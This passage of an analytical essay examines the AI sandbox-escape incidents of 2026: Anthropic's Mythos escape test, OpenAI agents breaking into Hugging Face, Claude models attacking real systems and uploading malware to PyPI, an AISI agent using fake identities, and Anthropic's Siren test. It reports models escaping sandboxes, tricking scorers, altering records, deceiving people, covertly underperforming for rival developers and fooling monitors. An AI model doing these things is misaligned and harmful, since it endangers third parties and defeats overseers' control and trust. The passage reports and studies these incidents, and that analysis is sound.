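Several features of Anthropic's account look more like disclosure than marketing. Anthropic called the escape "requested" in the heading, described the exploit as only "moderately sophisticated" in the main text, and set out the limits of what the model did in a footnote. These details make the story less dramatic, and someone writing an advertisement could have left them out.

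The sandwich detail looks more like publicity, since someone evidently thought it made a better story. Anthropic put it in a footnote, which suggests that the company did not build its announcement around it, but Bowman then told the story on X to people who would not read the system card.

Malik's suggestion that confession can itself be a form of promotion is harder to assess. Applied without limits, it treats both flattering and embarrassing details as advertising, so no evidence could count against it. A fairer test is how much an admission harms the company. By that test, admitting the escape was only mildly damaging, because it exposed a weak sandbox but made the model look capable. Other incidents on the same list, such as the shutdown of colleagues' evaluations, made no one look good. A company choosing incidents purely for their appeal to customers would probably have left those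 out.

The most likely explanation is that Anthropic was reporting incidents, this was one of them, and someone there enjoyed telling it. Ingram took a similar view of the whole launch, writing that Anthropic may overdo its publicity and that the model may also be as dangerous as the company claims. But Ingram was too generous in saying Anthropic was "doing everything it could" to isolate the model from the internet, since the company has admitted to misconfigured sandboxes.

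### Was the restricted release a commercial moat?

The restriction was a much bigger commercial decision than the footnote. AIChief's *Anthropic's Mythos* describes two ways the restriction could have helped the company. First, having fewer users would give rivals fewer chances at distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better model's answers. Second, large customers would get something their competitors could not buy. AIChief still thought a carefully managed release was responsible.

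Ottenheimer called the programme's funding a "reverse sales pitch". Most of what Anthropic promised was free use of the product it wanted the partners to endorse, after which they would pay five times the price of Opus 4.6. This is a fair description of a free trial, and some partners may well have become customers. But if the aim was money, the trial was expensive, since Anthropic also gave up selling the model to everybody else for nine weeks.

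How much Anthropic gave up by waiting depends on how much computing power it had. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* describes a theory that Anthropic could not have served the public in April and that later deals for more computing power made the June release possible. The running costs mentioned in the leaked draft announcement give this theory some support. If it is right, Anthropic gave up less by being cautious than it seemed to. But a shortage of computing power would not protect Anthropic from competitors, and a company that can't meet existing demand has no reason to create more by scaring people.

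The moat also did a poor job of keeping competitors out. OpenAI made a similar limited release of GPT-5.4-Cyber the same month, though Zvi considered it less capable than Mythos in *AI #164*. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also ahead of the AI Security Institute's forecast. Anthropic did gain a few weeks in which its model was the one banks and governments were talking about, which was surely worth something.

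The moat theory is also hard to reconcile with the charge of exaggeration. If small models could do the same work for pennies, then keeping Mythos Preview from the public deprived people of very little, and the AI Commons essay's charge of a cartel is much weaker. A critic can hold both views by arguing that Anthropic sold exclusivity that did not exist. But that sales tactic would work only until customers compared the products, and the partners included several of the companies best able to do so.

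One objection to the restriction applies whether or not Anthropic was sincere, and would apply even if the model had never sent an email. Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, argued that a technology able to find thousands of exploitable flaws should not be subject only to the judgment of its makers, "however well intentioned". In their view, a for-profit corporation should not take such risks on society's behalf or limit society's choices about its own security.

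### The public release of Fable 5

On 9 June, two months after calling Mythos too dangerous to release, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5 to the public. Marcus took this as vindication in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. He wrote that the company had "tacked some guardrails on" and released Mythos after a scare that had raised Anthropic's valuation. He called this method "Scare, hype, release" and traced it to 2019, when OpenAI initially withheld its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous. Some of the people behind that decision, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later founded Anthropic.

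Marcus is right that the change was quick, and that outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for when the safeguards were good enough. But the release was consistent with what Anthropic had said in April. It wrote then that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but that its "eventual goal" was to let users deploy models of that class safely once it had developed better safeguards. The software developer Simon Willison, who quoted the passage at the time, found the security risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off.

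Anthropic described Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model, so the public never got Mythos Preview itself. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic expected its filters to divert some harmless work to a weaker model along with the risky requests. If the danger had been a pretext, the company would have had little reason to keep blocking dangerous uses when doing so would annoy paying customers.

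The GPT-2 comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. Marcus sees seven years of warnings as a routine, but Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, observes that AI company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Their consistency suggests that they meant the warnings, but it doesn't show that they were right about GPT-2 or Mythos.

The dispute over Fable 5 later embarrassed both Anthropic and its sceptics. Soon after the model's release, someone found a way round its safeguards, and the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to comply. It protested that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. AISLE had made a very similar argument about Mythos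 Preview in April, so Anthropic was now using the sceptics' argument to defend its own product. The government, meanwhile, was treating the model as a matter of national security, which suggests it did not consider the model a harmless gimmick, though it could have been mistaken.

The business newsletter Stratechery answered the cynics while conceding much of their case. *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, written while Anthropic's staff were in Washington trying to resolve the dispute, sympathizes with people who considered the company's warnings scaremongering. But it judges Fable 5 so much better than other models that the cautious launch of its predecessor seems plausibly justified. It argues that the safety arguments work because Anthropic believes them, and calls the tendency of the company's safety policies to help its business "the most beautiful coincidence in the world".

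Stratechery had a better example of this coincidence than any in the escape story. At launch, Fable 5 was meant to give deliberately worse help to people building advanced AI models, without telling them. Anthropic said this would avoid speeding up less careful developers, but it would also have hindered Anthropic's competitors. After complaints, the company agreed to pass such requests openly to a weaker model instead. Anthropic could have chosen the original policy because it sincerely believed AI was dangerous or because it wanted to stay ahead, so its real motive can't be inferred from the policy. The motive for the sandwich footnote is similarly hard to infer, though far less was at stake.

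Since the escape test was not the reason for the restriction, the release has little bearing on whether the email story was honest.

### The cost to Anthropic's credibility

Some people who believed Anthropic also objected to the launch. A LessWrong contributor argued that the public has limited patience for warnings about AI, and that companies use it up when they make alarming claims they stand to profit from, especially if the evidence is weak. The contributor thought the campaign could do damage even if everything in it was true, because people who had dismissed Mythos as a stunt would be slower to believe the next warning. The contributor wanted Anthropic to test other companies' models alongside its own, run proper controls, admit its conflict of interest and let independent evaluators take the lead.

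A commenter added that Anthropic could have arranged its partnerships discreetly and let the AI Security Institute publish its findings as usual. Instead it built a glossy website that looked like a product launch. Marketing is therefore a sensible first guess for someone who knows only that Anthropic is a company.

Others in the discussion doubted that a quieter approach would have helped, because determined sceptics would have found another reason for disbelief, and silence after the March leak might have encouraged rumours and the same accusations. One commenter argued that the audience that mattered was security professionals and governments, not newspaper readers. Another objection was that nobody should want companies to wait for overwhelming proof before disclosing a safety problem.

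That last point is a good defence of publishing the escape test, but it does less to excuse how Anthropic wrote it up. Anthropic could have reported how many attempts the model had made, or what was wrong with the sandbox, without delaying the disclosure. Either would have given sceptics firmer evidence to judge than the detail about the researcher's lunch.

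## Later cases in which no one told the model to escape

From July 2026, it became much harder to argue that AI models escape only when told to. OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to do either. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute then found that models in their tests had attacked real organisations or people. Those models already had internet access, so they had not broken out of anything.

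| Case | What the models were told to do | How they got online |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's escape test, reported in April | Escape the sandbox and message the researcher | They got past the sandbox's restrictions |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Solve hacking exercises | They broke through the barrier |
| Anthropic's four incidents, from January | Solve hacking exercises, supposedly without internet access | Someone had left the connection open by mistake |
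| AI Security Institute, July | Solve hacking exercises | The institute allowed it |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to report the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the entire intrusion. The system had reached some internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models. The company did not know whose system it was or which model powered it, and it reported the intrusion to the police.

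Investigators wanted to use AI to work through a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial models, but these blocked their requests because the safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models. They had been taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, with the filters that normally block dangerous hacking switched off. Their sandbox had no direct internet access, but they could download software packages through an internal service. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get online. They then guessed that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and broke in to get them.

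OpenAI had told the models to hack, as a sceptic could fairly point out, but the targets in the exercise included neither OpenAI's own network nor Hugging Face. Anthropic's escape test was different because the model's task was to get out.

An earlier failed attempt is a better answer to the mockers than the successful break-in, because the task did not call for hacking. According to OpenAI's later technical report, on 8 May an agent (a model that works through a task using software tools) was asked to complete a spreadsheet during training. The task was unintentionally impossible because it depended on online files that the agent could not reach. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried, without success, to break into the package service to get online.

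Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note on the same service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the service became a message board. By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to help them reach the internet.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examined about 1,300 transcripts from the week of the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt (2026) summarised their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used a message board to help one another cheat on ExploitGym, and 700 of them joined the attack. One agent had started the board after deciding that it couldn't solve its exercise legitimately.

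The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They put great effort into making their cheating look legitimate, and some tried to alter the records of what they had done. But the investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The attack was on a far larger scale than the April incidents, but the agents' behavior resembles Anthropic's explanation of those incidents, which was that the model was trying to complete its task by unwanted means.

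OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but its agreement with the two groups limited them to studying the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the affair, or check the company's own report.

An internal OpenAI team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the package service, and investigators discovered that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but agents had internet access again the next day.

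OpenAI's first statement said its security team had discovered the activity internally. But the alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face published its disclosure, and OpenAI did not connect the two events until 20 July. The company later acknowledged that it could have responded earlier to some of the signs.

The first statement also named GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, before mentioning a more capable one. According to Greenblatt, GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for only about 5% of the activity. Most of it came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI has since shut that model down. A prototype trained for persistence is a poor guide to how ordinary products will behave, but its behaviour is relevant to what developers should expect from their unreleased models.

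### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that, in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The two that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

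The models were working on exercises built by Irregular, an outside company. In each one, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt did not limit where the model could look.

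Anthropic emphasised that this differed from OpenAI's case. Its models had used an open path, and it wrote that none had deliberately tried to escape. The incidents are therefore more useful as evidence of what a model may do once it is outside a sandbox, and they give little evidence of whether it will break out without being told to.

Claude Opus 4.7 was given a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. When it had trouble reaching the fictional company, it attacked the real website and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it realised the target was real and carried on anyway. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded the company was real.

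Claude Mythos 5, the later model available to Glasswing partners, took the most extreme steps. It uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public site from which programmers install Python code. The software was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 then used the company's credentials to get further into its systems.

Mythos 5 had considered early on that it might be on the real internet, where uploading the software would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed that possibility, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged.

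On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that its first search had missed, according to Infosecurity Magazine. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outsiders' systems in January 2026, the month before Anthropic's staff first got access to Claude Mythos Preview. So when Anthropic published its story about the sandwich in April, a less capable Claude model had already attacked real systems without the company knowing. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic was carefully staging escapes for publicity.

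The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. Anthropic reported that the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The result is reassuring, but AI reviewers can be misled. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated.

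In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September, it thought it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It instead blamed recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue.

The evidence came partly from replaying sections of the incidents with changes. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but still attacked. It stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that they were real. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same computer output without the earlier part of the session were much more likely to recognise that it came from a real system.

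The most encouraging part of the July account may have been luck. The research model that had stopped of its own accord usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran the session. Opus 4.7 did better in the reruns than its original conduct suggested, attacking much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic then built an imitation of the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models were willing only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right this time, so it is unclear how they would behave on the real internet.

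### The UK institute's report

The AI Security Institute had its own incident that July. Its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 attempts by seven models at simulated hacking challenges. In ten of the attempts, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. By contrast, the model in Anthropic's escape test told the researcher what it had done and then published the details.

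AISI said this was not an escape, although some headlines called it one. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and none of them tried to break out of the sandbox that separated them from its other systems. It had also switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. It found no real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

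Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so their number makes the behaviour look more widespread than it was. The institute also mistakenly used a faulty prompt in some runs, which led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding the intended limits, and failed to tell the agents to leave real people alone. Yet some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. The institute could not determine how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

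More cases emerged in October. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that Claude had submitted real online forms and worked around websites' restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) described one result, a false tip to officials in a real homicide case, in which the model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case."

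### Siren

Accidents are a poor way to measure how often models leave a sandbox without being told to, because the circumstances differ and nobody knows how many similar sessions passed without an escape. Anthropic built a test called Siren to measure this. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) explains that the test gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something outside that would help it finish.

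*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a news summary on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that Anthropic used 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait might be a file, a set of credentials or an imitation of an internet service. The instructions sometimes add pressure, such as urgency, but they never tell the model to leave the sandbox or permit it to use anything outside. A second, stronger sandbox surrounds the first so that nothing real is at risk.

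Siren distinguishes between reaching outside, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorisation. The newest models, the Claude 5.5 family and Claude Mythos 5.2, reached outside or tried to in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%. The misuse rate was 25.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1.

These results contradict the claim that models escape only when asked. But they also suggest that many of the models were not deliberately disobeying, and may not have known or considered where the boundary was. When Anthropic described the sandbox and its rules in the prompt, and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, attempts to reach outside fell by 68% to 96%, leaving a rate of about 2% or less for the newest models.

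Anthropic tried two more protections, a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox and an automatic check on each action before it runs. With all three in place, misuse fell to zero in five of the models tested and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* that the company now runs Siren on every new Claude model before release.

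The percentages don't measure the chance that Claude will leave a sandbox at work, because Anthropic designed the scenarios to be tempting, made the sandboxes easy to leave, and ran the models without the safeguards that its products have. But temptation of this kind is not rare. *When an agent can escape* (claudenews, 2026), a short commentary, pointed out that agents in ordinary use also run into missing credentials and dead ends.

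The improvement in the newer models is also uncertain. They may behave better partly because they suspect they are being tested, which claudenews thought could make the results much less meaningful. Anthropic believes that training on boundaries helped but has not fully explained the change. It also developed both the models and the test, so sceptics would have little reason to rely on the results until an outside group repeated the work.

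### Sceptics and their critics after July

Simon Willison, who had found the security risks of Mythos credible in April, wrote "It happened again!" about Anthropic's July disclosure (Willison, 2026). He called the incidents "something of a pattern", though less impressive than OpenAI's, and used the same three words about the UK institute's report a week later. Bruce Schneier, who had objected in April to leaving such decisions to Anthropic, called the pattern "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). The term presumably refers to the genies in stories who grant a wish in a way the wisher never intended.

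Some people still suspected marketing after the July disclosure. The headline of Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* included the question "Real worry or marketing?", and the law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools.

This theory fits the later cases worse than it fits the email. In April, outsiders had only Anthropic's word that anything had happened. In July, Hugging Face reported a crime before it knew who was behind it, and OpenAI then had to admit that its own models were responsible. The UK institute is a government body with no model to sell. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, did say afterwards that the incident supported the company's long-standing case for open AI, but that is no reason to think the break-in was staged.

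Critics such as Yann LeCun, who blamed careless engineering, had a much better case. Waseem Ahmed, head of engineering at the company Secure, told SecurityBrief UK that the phrase "AI went rogue" missed the point of the institute's incident, because the agent had neither turned evil nor escaped. He said it had been given a hard problem, and deception was a by-product of trying to solve it. Sophos concluded from Anthropic's incidents that companies should assume an agent can reach the whole internet until they have shown that it can't.

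Both Anthropic and the institute accept that better controls could have prevented their incidents, but that does not make the models' behaviour harmless. A misconfigured network explains how Mythos 5 could reach PyPI, but not why it tried to get money for a phone number. It needed the number to open an email account, and the account to upload its booby-trapped software. Ahmed also concedes that the agent deceived people when nobody had told it to.

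The later incidents involved other models and do not establish whether the email arrived as described, how well Anthropic had built the sandbox, or how many attempts the model needed. They make the escape easier to believe, but few critics had denied that it happened. They also do not change the fact that the model had been asked to get out, as *The Anthropic scam?* said.

Claude Mythos Preview's public posts also remain unexplained. OpenAI's agents used public websites for practical purposes, including a code-sharing site, and stored some of what they had taken in public datasets. Claude Mythos Preview may also have had a practical use for its posts, but Anthropic has reported no evidence of this.

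European regulators may obtain more information than the companies have volunteered. On 4 December, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. The Commission is reportedly acting because both companies' agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, a description that fits OpenAI's case well but Anthropic's only loosely. The Commission's power to act is uncertain. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the EU's AI Act exempts such tests as research.
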